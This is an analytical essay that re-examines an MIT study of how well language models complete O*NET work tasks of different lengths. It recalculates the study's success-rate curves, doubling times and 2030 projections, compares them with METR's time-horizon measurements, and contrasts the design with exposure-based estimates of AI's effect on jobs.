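The authors say only that T is in "time units", but the median task shows which unit they used. In minutes, 2.75 hours is 165, and log10 165 is 2.217. The equation then gives

1.017 − 0.269 × 2.217 = 0.421, or a success rate of 60.4%.

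If time were measured in hours, the same task would have a predicted success rate of 71%, which is far too high for data with an overall rate of 60%. The published coefficients therefore require time in minutes. Anyone reusing the paper's numbers should check the unit each time, because one April table, which reports straight-line fits to average success rates, makes sense only in hours.

The July curve gives these success rates across all 41 models:

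| Task duration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 2 hours 45 minutes | 60% |
| 8 hours | 57% |
| 25 hours | 54% |

MIT FutureTech offers one possible explanation for the curve's shape. In this explanation, each task contains a chain of critical steps, longer tasks have longer chains, and one serious mistake at any step ruins the answer. The number of steps a model completes before its first serious mistake varies from case to case. If the logarithm of that number follows a certain bell-shaped distribution, the share of tasks completed follows the equation above. The slope is then steeper when chains grow faster with task duration, and flatter when the number of steps a model can complete varies more.

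Their results don't depend on this explanation. A curve based on a different assumption about how errors accumulate gave a similarly weak effect of duration. A straight line also works well over the observed range. When they sorted the April data into ten groups by duration, average success fell 7.2 points for each tenfold increase in duration, close to the 7.6 points from the logistic curve. The choice of curve matters more for projections, which go beyond the data.

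### Results by job family

In July, Legal (49.8%) and Installation, Maintenance, and Repair (69.0%) were 19.2 points apart, which is more than sampling error can explain. The margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points even if the five scores in each rating session contained no more information than a single score. Many of the job families in between are too close together to rank.

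The researchers also estimated a separate slope for each family. These are some of the April results, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors:

| Job family | Evaluations | Slope | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Care and Service | 485 | −0.93 | −1.46 to −0.40 |
| Management | 1,920 | −0.31 | −0.51 to −0.11 |
| Computer and Mathematical | 1,955 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.07 |
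| Legal | 250 | −0.04 | −0.67 to 0.59 |
| Installation, Maintenance, and Repair | 120 | −0.13 | −1.27 to 1.01 |

Personal care is the clearest exception to the rising-tide pattern. Making a task ten times longer would lower a 60% success rate there by about 23 percentage points.

Mertens and colleagues found slopes clearly below zero in only six of the 22 families, and wrote that most families follow the rising-tide pattern. That conclusion is too strong for the small families. The range for Installation, Maintenance, and Repair includes both a 30-point drop for a tenfold longer task and a large increase, so the April data are consistent with either a rising tide or a wave. That family had almost eight times as many evaluations by July, which should narrow the range to roughly a third of its April width.

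### Larger models and newer models

To compare the effects of size and release date, the researchers fitted separate curves for models above and below 100 billion parameters, and for models released before and after the start of 2025. The April coefficients imply the following success rates:

| Task duration | Smaller | Larger | Gap | Older | Newer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 65% | 75% | 11 points | 67% | 73% | 7 points |
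| 1 hour | 58% | 68% | 10 points | 59% | 66% | 7 points |
| 24 hours | 49% | 56% | 7 points | 48% | 56% | 8 points |

Newer models did better than older ones by a similar amount at every task length. Larger models had their biggest advantage on short tasks. The paper calls their gains on long tasks "modest", which slightly understates them, since being larger still helped about as much as being newer on a 24-hour task.

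The evidence that larger models have less of an advantage on longer tasks is also fairly weak. The difference in slope between larger and smaller models was −0.096, with a standard error of 0.045, so it only just passes the usual test for statistical significance. If the pattern is real, one reason may be that long tasks require a model to combine many steps, which might take extra training rather than more parameters. Or the 700-word limit may have left large models little room to do better than smaller ones on a week-long task.

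### Adding the release date

For the trend over time, the researchers used only the frontier models and added a second term to the equation:

probability of success = Λ(α + δ × R + β × log10 T).

R is the model's release date, in years since 1 January 2023, and δ is the yearly gain in log-odds. In July, α was 0.438, β was −0.308 and δ was 0.411, so each additional year in release date multiplied the odds of success by e^0.411, or about 1.5.

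For a 90-minute task, log10 T is 1.954, so duration contributes −0.308 × 1.954 = −0.602. The rest of the calculation is:

| Release date | R | Log-odds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2024 | 1.37 | 0.438 + 0.563 − 0.602 = 0.399 | 60% |
| Mid-August 2025 | 2.62 | 0.438 + 1.077 − 0.602 = 0.913 | 71% |
| 1 January 2030 | 7.00 | 0.438 + 2.877 − 0.602 = 2.713 | 94% |

The first two rows match the July abstract. The third goes more than four years beyond the newest model in the data.

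The yearly gain in percentage points is roughly δ × p × (1 − p), where p is the current success rate and δ is the yearly rise in log-odds. With the July coefficient for δ, the gain is 10.3 points a year at a 50% success rate but only 3.7 at 90%. Progress would therefore look slower as models approached 100%, even if the log-odds kept rising at the same pace.

The equation assumes that the slope stays the same as models improve. When the researchers let it change in the April data, it steepened by 0.032 a year, with a standard error of 0.052, so they kept it constant. Including the change would have made almost no difference to the forecast for a typical task in 2029.

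### Doubling times and halving times

The equation can also show how much longer a task newer models can handle at the same success rate. Doubling T lowers the log-odds by log10(2) × |β|, and each year of progress raises them by δ. The two cancel out after

log10(2) × |β| / δ years.

For April, this is 0.301 × 0.387 / 0.369 = 0.316 years, or 3.8 months. For July, it is 0.301 × 0.308 / 0.411 = 0.226 years, or 2.7 months.

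Both versions tested the same models, so the apparent speedup of about 40% between them comes from changes in the estimates. The estimated yearly gain rose by 11%, which alone would have shortened the doubling time to 3.4 months. The flatter slope accounts for the rest, about two-thirds of the change.

A flatter slope shortens the doubling time because success rates then fall less as tasks get longer. If the July slope were half as steep and the yearly gain stayed the same, the doubling time would fall to 1.4 months, although no model would be improving any faster in log-odds. If the curve were nearly flat, a tiny improvement would let models handle far longer tasks at the same success rate.

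For this reason, the authors prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. For the same reason, their doubling time is a poor basis for comparing the speed of progress with METR's, whose curve is much steeper. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, and *metr time horizons now 10x year* reports a much faster rate since 2024 in its 2026 update.

The length of task that models can handle also depends heavily on what counts as success. By the April paper's estimate, frontier models in the second quarter of 2024 succeeded half the time on tasks of about three hours. Raising the success threshold from 7 to 8 cut that estimate to nine minutes. Across all models and tasks, the same change lowers the July success rate only from 60% to 50%.

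The estimated doubling time also depends somewhat on which models count as frontier. The 90% range for April's doubling time was 2.9 to 4.6 months. With a stricter list of frontier models, the estimate rose to 4.4 months, with a range of 2.5 to 6.2.

The researchers also calculated how long the failure rate takes to halve. This was 2.4 to 3.2 years in April, depending on task duration, and Murray gives 2.2 to 2.8 years for July. The researchers compared the failure rate in December 2024 with the rate the equation gives a year later. For a 90-minute task, the July equation gives failure rates of about 35% and, a year later, 26%, which implies a halving time of 2.4 years.

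Halving times for failure rates are more useful than doubling times for task length to an employer who gives a model the same 90-minute task every week and wants to know how often the result will be unusable.

Unlike the doubling time, the halving time changes under this equation, falling towards 1.7 years (the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 0.411) as failures become rare. In the projections, the failure rate therefore falls by a larger percentage each year than it has so far. If failures on the 90-minute task kept halving every 2.4 years instead, the success rate would be 92% at the start of 2030 rather than 94%.

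### April's headline and its own equation

In the April abstract, success on tasks of three to four hours rises from about 50% to about 65%. The coefficients in the same paper (0.650, −0.387 and 0.369) give a different result. The authors don't print the figures in the last column below, which use the middle of each quarter as the release date:

| Measure | April text | April equation |
|---|---|---|
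| Success on 3–4-hour tasks, Q2 2024 | about 50% | 56–57% |
| Success on 3–4-hour tasks, Q3 2025 | about 65% | 67–68% |
| Task length at 50% success, Q2 2024 | 3–4 hours | 16 hours |
| Task length at 50% success, Q3 2024 | about a day | 28 hours |

A "day" here seems to mean 24 hours of work, since the paper's charts place one day after eight hours.

The text also conflicts with the 3.8-month doubling time, because going from three or four hours to 24 in three months would take almost three doublings. The April projection chart shows another figure, nine hours, as a label on the curve that starts at 50%. That figure fits the equation for a model released in early 2024.

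The 50% figure probably comes from the separate curves the researchers fitted to each quarter as a check. The curve for the second quarter of 2024 used only three models, and one of them, GPT-4, dates from 2023. The main equation accounts for GPT-4's age, but a quarterly curve treats its answers as typical of mid-2024. Applying the main equation to the three models' own release dates gives an average of roughly 53% on these tasks, which explains about half the gap. Chance could explain the rest, because there were few answers.

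For a 90-minute task, the April equation gives success rates of 60% in the second quarter of 2024 and 70% in the third quarter of 2025, almost exactly what the July abstract reports. The two versions are therefore much closer than their abstracts suggest. Journalists who reported a rise from 50% to 65% quoted the April paper correctly, but its main equation shows a gain of about 11 points rather than 15.

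The April paper's introduction also describes gains of 8 to 11 percentage points as annual, but the results section gives the same range for the full 15 months. The results section must be right, because a yearly gain of 0.369 in log-odds can raise the success rate by at most 9.2 points.

### Projections to 2029 and 2030

The researchers made their projections for most text-based tasks (80–95% by 2029 in April, 88–97% by 2030 in July) by putting later release dates into the equation. Using both equations for the same task and the same dates shows how little the forecast changed. For a task of 2 hours 45 minutes:

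| | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| April equation | 88% | 91% |
| July equation | 90% | 93% |

The new data added about two points, and moving the date by a year added about three.

These are averages for tasks of a given length, so some tasks will remain well below them. They also count minimally sufficient answers as successes. Near-perfect success would take much longer. Under the July equation, 90-minute tasks reach an average success rate of 95% in mid-2030 but 99% only in 2034.

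Mertens and colleagues call the projections an upper bound, and give several reasons why progress might slow down:

- developers have already increased the computing power behind leading models by several orders of magnitude, and doing so again may cost too much
- improvements in training methods may be slowing
- physical limits may hold back further advances in hardware

These are good reasons to expect a slowdown, but they don't make the projection an upper bound, because progress could also speed up. Success on a 90-minute task would reach 94% by the start of 2030 at the old pace, 86% if the yearly gain halved after August 2025, and 99% if it doubled. METR's faster recent trend shows that progress could accelerate, at least on software tasks. The same post about METR's update forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, though, once reinforcement learning, a type of training, takes up a sizable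 share of developers' computing budgets.

Rater errors could also limit the measured success rate. The logistic curve can rise to 100%, but scores can reach that level only if workers pass every good answer. If they wrongly rejected 17.6% of good answers, the error rate in the earlier disagreement example, a perfect model would score about 82%. The true error rate is unknown, and workers may agree more often when answers are excellent. Still, a plateau in the scores around 2028 could mean that the models had stopped improving or that the test could no longer measure improvement.

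The researchers could already test the projection with newer models. For a frontier model released in November 2026, the July equation predicts a 79% success rate on a task of 2 hours 45 minutes. If the rate of progress had halved after August 2025, the figure would be about 75%, and if progress had stopped, 70%. A few thousand new evaluations should be enough to distinguish these cases. The researchers would need to include some older models in the same rating sessions, because otherwise they could mistake stricter ratings from a new group of workers for a slowdown.

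### Why a success rate is not an adoption rate

Even if models reach 94%, employers may not hand over 94% of these tasks. A firm must first pay to give the model the information that the test supplied. For the project manager's presentation, someone would have to connect the model to the project-tracking and finance systems, or copy the numbers over each time.

The firm also needs to check the output. Thompson and Saccocio argue that businesses should judge AI by its full cost per task, including review and correction. Suppose a task takes a worker 90 minutes, reviewing the model's answer takes 15, and the worker redoes every failed answer from scratch. The average time per task is then

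15 + (1 − success rate) × 90 minutes.

At a 60% success rate, the task takes an average of 51 minutes, a saving of 39 minutes. At 94%, it takes about 20 minutes. In practice, the saving at 60% might be larger because most failed answers need only editing, or smaller if the reviewer misses errors.

Short tasks can be less attractive to automate even though models do better on them. Suppose a waiter needs five minutes to write a restaurant bill and four to check one written by a model. If the model succeeds 70% of the time, checking every bill and rewriting the failed ones takes an average of 5.5 minutes per bill, so the waiter would be faster working alone.

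Firms also face "last-mile" costs, the expense of fitting a general model to their own data and procedures. If a worker costs $30 an hour, saving 39 minutes is worth $19.50, so a firm that spent $20,000 on setup would recover it after about a thousand tasks. That would take under three months at 20 tasks a day and almost 20 years at one a week. Thompson also said in his interview with Lorica that fixed costs favour larger firms.

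The price of running the model matters too. A single written answer usually costs very little, but agents can be expensive. Artificial Analysis lists a cost of $26.54 per task for Claude Fable 5.2, which is more than the $19.50 the AI would save. The tasks in that index are probably harder than most in the MIT study, though.

Work made up of many connected tasks is even harder to hand over to AI. A model can write a good answer to each part of a project and still fail to deliver the complete project. *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), MIT FutureTech's announcement of the April results, cites findings that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

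Regulation can rule out automation even when it would save money. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters, for example, first has to establish whether it's allowed to send patient records to the company that runs the model. If it isn't, a higher success rate won't change its decision.

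## Whether the method explains the weak effect of task length

METR found that AI success falls steeply as research and software tasks get longer. In the July version, Mertens and colleagues put METR's slope at −1.08 and their own at −0.27, and they suspect the difference comes mainly from the kind of work tested. Errors in task duration and in scoring probably explain part of it too, because both flatten the measured slope.

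### How METR measures time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method. They used 170 tasks:

- 66 single steps of software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password
- 97 tasks of one minute to 30 hours, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity
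- seven machine-learning research projects of eight hours each

People with relevant experience made timed attempts at most of these tasks, for a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average suited to times that differ by multiples. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no successful attempt.

The models worked as agents that could run commands, see the results and try again, and they usually made eight attempts at each task. A program scored the final result. Kwa and colleagues fitted a separate logistic curve for each model and calculated its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

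For OpenAI's o3, released in early 2025, the horizon was about 110 minutes. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimated it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

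### What the slope of −1.08 refers to

The MIT researchers measure the slope per tenfold increase in task length, while METR measures it per doubling. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the log-odds of success for an individual model fall by about 0.6 on average each time task length doubles. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so the equivalent MIT slope is −0.6 × 3.32, or about −2.0. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon is roughly a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, which also implies a slope of about −2.0.

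A slope of −1.08 is therefore about half as steep as the curve for a typical individual model in METR's data. Mertens and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it, but they probably fitted one curve to all of METR's models together, as they did with their own data. Pooling flattens the curve when models differ greatly. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds and o3's was almost two hours, so the models' average success declines gradually over that range even though each model's success drops quickly.

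In a comment on the forum post *how to game the metr plot*, a reader gives the slope of a straight line through METR's average success rates as −0.072 per doubling of task length, or a drop of about 24 percentage points for a tenfold increase. That corresponds to a log-odds slope of roughly −1.0 to −1.2, so −1.08 appears to be a pooled slope in the same unit as the MIT figure.

| | Slope | Success on a task ten times longer, starting from 60% |
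|---|---|---|
| Typical METR model, own curve | −2.0 | 17% |
| METR models, pooled | −1.08 | 34% |
| MIT models, pooled | −0.27 | 53% |

To avoid reporting time horizons that aren't meaningful, METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half the models have a slope below 0.25 per doubling. The MIT slope is 0.08 per doubling, so the MIT data would almost certainly be excluded. This is another reason not to compare the MIT doubling times with METR's.

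### Short tasks, mixed data and the choice of curve

Very short tasks don't explain why METR's curve is steeper. O*NET has nothing as short as choosing a file name, and models nearly always succeed at such tasks, which could have made METR's curve steep. But when Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data without the shortest tasks, the slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99. In the forum commenter's similar check, the straight line became slightly steeper, at −0.076 per doubling.

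Pooling the models doesn't explain the weak effect of task length either. When the MIT researchers accounted for differences between models, the slope was −0.25. They also fitted a curve for each model, and few of these were steeper than the pooled curve. The gap between individual models is therefore wider than the paper's comparison suggests, with slopes of about −2.0 against close to −0.3.

Mixing occupations could flatten a curve in the same way. METR (2026) noted in January that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. If occupations differed that much, comparing tasks only within the same occupation should give a steeper slope. In the MIT data, this comparison gave a flatter slope of −0.17.

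The results by job family also count against subject matter alone as the explanation for the weak effect of task length. The steepest slope in July was −0.39, for Personal Care and Service, which had an April estimate of −0.93. Computer and Mathematical, the family closest to METR's subject matter, had a slope of −0.29, with a 95% range of −0.41 to −0.17.

The choice of curve matters little, since the alternative formula gave a similarly weak effect. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises as human completion time goes from two to 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. About 90% of the MIT evaluations concern tasks of at least 30 minutes, where METR's curve is steep.

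### How errors in duration flatten the slope

METR timed people on most of its tasks. The MIT raters only estimated how long a task would take, and nearly all of them did so after reading five answers.

Suppose some raters say a week for a job that really takes a day, and others say five minutes for one that takes an hour. The tasks recorded as very long then include shorter ones, on which models do better. The tasks recorded as very short include longer ones, on which models do worse. Success rates at the two ends move closer together, and the slope flattens even if the errors are completely random. As a rule of thumb,

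recorded slope ≈ true slope × (variance of true durations / variance of recorded durations),

with durations on a log scale.

Mertens and colleagues used a simulation to test whether errors in their recorded task durations could explain the weak effect. They assumed a true slope of −1.08 and added larger and larger random errors to the durations until the slope flattened to −0.27. By then, half the durations were wrong by a factor of at least 5.5. They call errors of that size implausibly large and conclude that such errors are unlikely to explain the gap, though they accept that errors may flatten the slope somewhat.

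The test is flawed because it adds errors to the recorded durations as if they were correct, when they already contain the raters' errors. By the time the simulated slope reaches −0.27, the longest of the middle 80% of simulated durations is roughly 2,000 times the shortest. In the real data, the middle 80% runs from half an hour to 25 hours, a factor of 50.

The calculation should start from that observed spread and work out how much of it could be error. On a log scale (base 10), a factor of 50 between the 10th and 90th percentiles corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.66. Errors would have to make up three-quarters of the variance to turn a true slope of −1.08 into −0.27. Their standard deviation would then be 0.66 × √0.75 = 0.57, which means a median error of only a factor of 2.4.

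| Median error | Share of recorded variance | Implied true slope | Factor spanned by the middle 80% of true durations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −0.27 | 50 |
| 1.7 times | 26% | −0.37 | 29 |
| 2.0 times | 47% | −0.51 | 17 |
| 2.4 times | 75% | −1.08 | 7 |
| 2.6 times | 87% | −2.0 | 4 |

These figures are calculated from the paper's published percentiles and do not appear in the paper itself. The calculation assumes that durations form a bell curve on the log scale, and that errors are unrelated to the true duration or to the scores. The rule of thumb is exact only for straight lines, but it should work well for a curve this shallow.

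### How large the errors probably are

A quick guess could plausibly be off by a factor of 2.4. The last column of the table is a better test. If errors explained the whole gap to −1.08, true durations would have a standard deviation of 0.33, only half that of the recorded ones.

The job families already differ by that much. Their average durations range from 1.3 hours in Healthcare Support to 21.3 hours in Architecture and Engineering, and random errors largely cancel out in such averages. Weighted by the number of evaluations, the averages have a standard deviation of about 0.34. If the true durations of all tasks varied no more than that, tasks within a family would all have to be about equally long, but every family surely has both long and short ones. A few very long tasks raise some averages, so 0.34 may be a little too high. Even so, random error is very unlikely to explain the whole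 gap, and Mertens and colleagues' conclusion holds although their test doesn't support it.

A smaller error could still matter a lot. METR (2026) examined its own task lengths in March and found that 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, as judged by timed attempts, with a median error of a factor of 2.0. For single timed attempts, 80% were within a factor of about three, with a median error of a factor of 1.7.

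If the MIT raters were as accurate as METR's researchers, the true slope would be about −0.5. The raters could well have been less accurate. They know their jobs, but each task instance normally has only one rater's guess, and METR's researchers sometimes consulted an expert.

Two other results fit a true slope of about −0.5. First, across the 22 families, the log-odds of success fall by about 0.5 for each tenfold rise in average duration, and these averages contain little random error. Second, the slope is flatter within occupations, which makes sense because comparing tasks within an occupation removes much of the real variation in duration but leaves the raters' errors. If half of the real variation lay between occupations, a true slope of −0.51 would be measured as about −0.18, close to the reported −0.17.

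This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Job families with long tasks, such as engineering and management, may have lower success rates because their work is harder in other ways or their raters are stricter.

With a slope of −0.5, making a task ten times longer would lower a 60% success rate by about 12 percentage points, rather than 6.6. That slope is much flatter than METR's curves, so the rising-tide description would still hold. The doubling time would change more, from 2.7 months to about five, if the frontier models' slope were corrected by the same proportion, because random errors in duration hardly affect the estimated yearly gain.

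Errors of this size distort METR's results less because its tasks cover a much wider range of lengths. If those lengths are spread evenly over a factor of 10,000, a median error of a factor of 2.0 flattens the slope by roughly 15%, compared with almost half in the MIT data.

### Checks the researchers could make

The July data already include ratings of two instances for each of 5,335 O*NET tasks, so the researchers could check how closely the two duration estimates agree when different workers made them. If random error explained the whole gap, the correlation would be at most about 0.25 on the log scale. A clearly higher correlation would rule out that explanation, but a low one would be harder to interpret because two instances of the same task can actually differ in length.

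Another option is METR's correction for noise, which adds increasing amounts of error to the durations, measures how the results change, and projects the trend back to zero error. Mertens and colleagues added error and measured the change but did not make the projection. The projection is uncertain and requires an estimate of how large the errors already are.

Timing people would be the most reliable solution, but at the average recorded duration of 10.6 hours, timing one person on each of 240 scenarios would take about as many hours as METR's original timing effort.

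It is also unclear when the raters gave their estimates. Mertens and colleagues write that only a pilot group, 0.6% of the data, gave them before seeing the answers. Yet in an appendix they report a slope of −0.262 using only estimates made before seeing the answers, and they give the sample size as all 60,845 evaluations. Using estimates made afterwards, the slope is −0.270. If every rater gave both estimates, seeing the answers made almost no difference to the slope, and comparing the two would also show how consistent each rater is.

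### The time for the job and the time for the answer

Raters may also have estimated how long the real job would take, not how long it would take to write the short text the models produced. The one-week estimate for the leadership programme is a likely example. If many raters did this, the recorded durations would vary far more than the amount of work in the test, and success would depend only weakly on them.

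METR came across a related problem with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Annotators had sorted the repairs by how long they would take an engineer who already knew the code, and Kwa and colleagues timed outside contractors on six of them:

| Annotators' category | Time METR assigned to it | Contractors' average time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes |
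| 1–4 hours | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes |

The longer repairs take 31 times as long as the shorter ones by the assigned times, but only four times as long by the contractors' times. A slope of −2.0 in contractor time would therefore be −0.8 in assigned time. Six repairs are too few for a precise correction, but they show that a slope can depend heavily on whose times researchers use.

Kwa and colleagues saw this again with repairs to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the contractors' times predicted the models' success better than the maintainers' times did. One change took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet the models failed at it in about 30 attempts. Like the maintainers, the MIT raters already knew the work when they estimated how long it takes.

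Mertens and colleagues point out that the 700-word limit probably hurts answers to long tasks most, which would make the curve steeper. But the limit may also flatten the curve. A one-hour task and a week-long task both end in a page or two of text, so the longer one may not give the model many more chances to make a serious mistake. The researchers could test this by removing the limit for a few hundred long tasks and asking raters to estimate how long it would take to produce exactly what the scenario requests.

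### Scoring errors

Random scoring errors also flatten the slope, because they pull every success rate towards 50%. Mertens and colleagues write that noise in the scores is unlikely to bias their estimates much. That would be true if they analysed a continuous score with random errors, but they analyse passes and failures. If raters wrongly passed or failed 17.6% of answers, the rate in the earlier example based on GDPval, the true slope would be about −0.43. If the task durations were also off by a median factor of 2.0, the true slope would be about −0.8, most of the way to the pooled METR figure. Both error figures come from other studies, so this calculation shows only what ordinary mistakes could do together.

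General leniency is a less convincing explanation. If the pass mark were too easy, a stricter one should produce a steeper slope, but the slope flattens from −0.26 for scores of 8 or more to −0.21 for a score of 9.

Missed errors are harder to rule out, because a rater who overlooks a mistake may give the answer a 9. Raters may also miss more errors on long tasks, since a nine-month programme is harder to check than a restaurant bill. If they accepted more bad answers on long tasks, the curve would look too flat. METR's automatic scoring avoids much of this problem because a program that doesn't work usually fails the test.

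### Open-ended and checkable work

Mertens and colleagues think the most important difference may be the kind of task. METR's original tasks mostly have a definite result that a computer can check, while many MIT tasks have several acceptable answers. A small mistake can stop a program from running, but a training plan with a weak section may still be usable. A long plan would then be only slightly more likely to fail than a short one.

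METR's comparison across fields includes a chart of the slopes, although the MIT researchers write that METR does not report the shape of the curve for different benchmarks. Success depends strongly on task length in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and only weakly in Video-MME, which tests questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning, because the questions stay about the same length. The same may be true of longer tasks in the MIT study, because the answers had a fixed word limit.

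Weak relationships also occur in software. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relationship between a job's price and o1's success. Price and video length both stand in for the time a person needs, as do the MIT raters' guesses, so weak relationships like these may partly reflect poor measures of difficulty. METR's comparison can't settle the question, partly because annotators guessed many of its human completion times, as a critic on the news site Transformer points out.

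Long tasks in METR's original set also tend to be messier, with unclear feedback, limited resources or a changing situation. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 such features and found that each extra one lowered success by about eight percentage points, beyond what length would predict. Messiness may therefore explain some of METR's steep slope. GPT-5 put the necessary information into every MIT scenario, so a long scenario may be nearly as tidy as a short one. Long projects in real jobs probably get messier, so success might fall faster with length than it did in the MIT test.

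METR's November update included the more open-ended task of designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an AI evaluation is a specialised job, and the staff would have had to use the results. The MIT raters judged what a hypothetical manager would accept, which may be an easier standard to meet on long, open-ended tasks.

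## How the design differs from exposure estimates and other tests of work

Most published figures about AI and jobs come from studies in which nobody graded AI output. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies for the O*NET programme, 16 of which used O*NET data. Most of the 19 score each occupation based on either what AI should be able to do or what people use it for. A smaller group of tests has people grade finished work, as the MIT study does.

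O*NET lists "Create project status presentations for delivery to customers or project personnel" as a task for project management specialists. The MIT study uses it as an example of a four-hour task, for which a worker scored five models' written answers from 1 to 9. Each of the other methods would record something different about the task.

### Rating tasks with a rubric

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. The journal *Science* published a short version in 2024. The researchers took 19,265 task statements from O*NET, along with 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are actions that several occupations may share. Each received one of these labels:

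| Label | Meaning | Narrow measure (α) | Middle measure (β) | Broad measure (ζ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Little or no time saved, or worse quality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E1 | A model in a chat window could halve the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2 | A model could halve the time only with extra software built around it | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

An occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks, usually with O*NET's "core" tasks counting twice as much as the others. About 15% of all tasks are exposed on the narrow measure, and between 47% and 56% on the broad one.

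GPT-4 rated the status presentation E2. NY AI Career Navigator's *Project Management Specialists*, a page on a prototype careers site for New York, shows this rating as "AI could help, but needs extra software". The site takes its labels from the GPT-4 ratings, as NY AI Career Navigator's *Methodology & sources* explains. An E2 task counts as zero, a half or one, depending on the exposure measure, so an occupation whose tasks were all E2 would be 0%, 50% or 100% exposed.

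A task rated E2 can still get a high score in the MIT study. Suppose the four hours consist of two hours collecting and reconciling figures, one hour writing and one hour laying out slides. A model that writes perfect text saves one hour, or 25%, which is too little for an E1. Software that also reads the project-tracking system and builds the slides could save more than half the time, so the task gets an E2. The MIT scenario includes the figures and requires only text, so a worker could still give the model's answer a 9.

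The exposure ratings come from people with little experience of most of the jobs. Eloundou's team labelled the clearly physical activities themselves, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the rest. These annotators knew language models well, but they mostly didn't see which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" applies to both a casino cashier at a counter and an online merchant, so no single label suits both. The MIT raters, by contrast, said they had worked in the occupation.

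GPT-4 then rated every task separately. Its labels for direct exposure matched the human labels 80.8% of the time. But people and GPT-4 each marked only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, so labelling at random at those rates would have produced about 75% agreement. The correlation between their labels was just 0.22, compared with 0.65 on the broad measure. GPT-4's ratings were apparently similar to people's on which tasks AI might eventually help with, but not on which ones a chat window could already speed up.

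Despite these problems, a rubric can cover nearly every occupation for very little money. It can also allow for tools that nobody has built yet, which the MIT study can't do because workers need an answer to score.

### From AI benchmarks to human abilities to jobs

Another approach connects AI research to occupations through the abilities that people need for their work. The best-known version is by Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses it as one of five sources in BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published with its employment projections in August 2026. The method works as follows:

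1. The researchers choose ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling.
2. People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge whether each application is related to each of the 52 abilities in O*NET, such as written expression or finger dexterity.
3. The researchers add up the answers to get an exposure score for each ability.
4. For each occupation, they average the ability scores, giving more weight to abilities that are important in the job and that it requires at a high level.

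The last step is

occupation score = Σ(a × L × I) / Σ(L × I),

where a is an ability's exposure score, L is the level the job requires, I is the ability's importance, and Σ means the sum over all abilities. Suppose a job needed only written expression, with an exposure of 0.8 and a weight (L × I) of 20, and finger dexterity, with an exposure of 0.2 and a weight of 5. Its score would be (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5) / 25 = 0.68.

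Tolan and colleagues (2021) linked 328 AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, to 14 cognitive abilities, and linked those abilities to 59 kinds of work task. They measured how much research activity each benchmark attracted, not how well AI performed on it.

Errors can enter at every link:

| Link | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Benchmark to AI capability | A system may do well on a test and poorly on similar problems at work. Busy research fields may have produced few working systems. |
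| AI capability to human ability | People judge whether an application is related to an ability, not whether it performs as well as a person. |
| Ability to occupation | Two jobs can need the same ability for very different work. |
| Abilities to one score | High exposure on one ability makes up for low exposure on another, even if the job can't be done without both. |

These errors can compound quickly. If each of the first three links correlated at 0.8 with what it is supposed to represent, and their errors were independent, the correlation at the end of the chain would be 0.8³, or about 0.51.

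Felten's method would give project management specialists a score based on abilities such as written and oral expression, and that score would stay the same if O*NET deleted the status presentation task. Tolan's method would cover only a general type of task, not a slide deck for a customer specifically.

The benchmarks at the start of the chain are easier to extend to new models than the MIT design. Anyone can run a new model on the same questions and score it the same way, and METR's time horizons share this advantage. The MIT researchers have to recruit workers again to test a new model.

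### Counting what people use AI for

AI companies can also examine what their customers already do with their products. Anthropic began publishing such data in its Economic Index in 2025. The NYC Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated* describes how researchers match conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks and then match the tasks to occupations.

In 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic developed this into a measure they call observed exposure. According to BLS, they made these choices:

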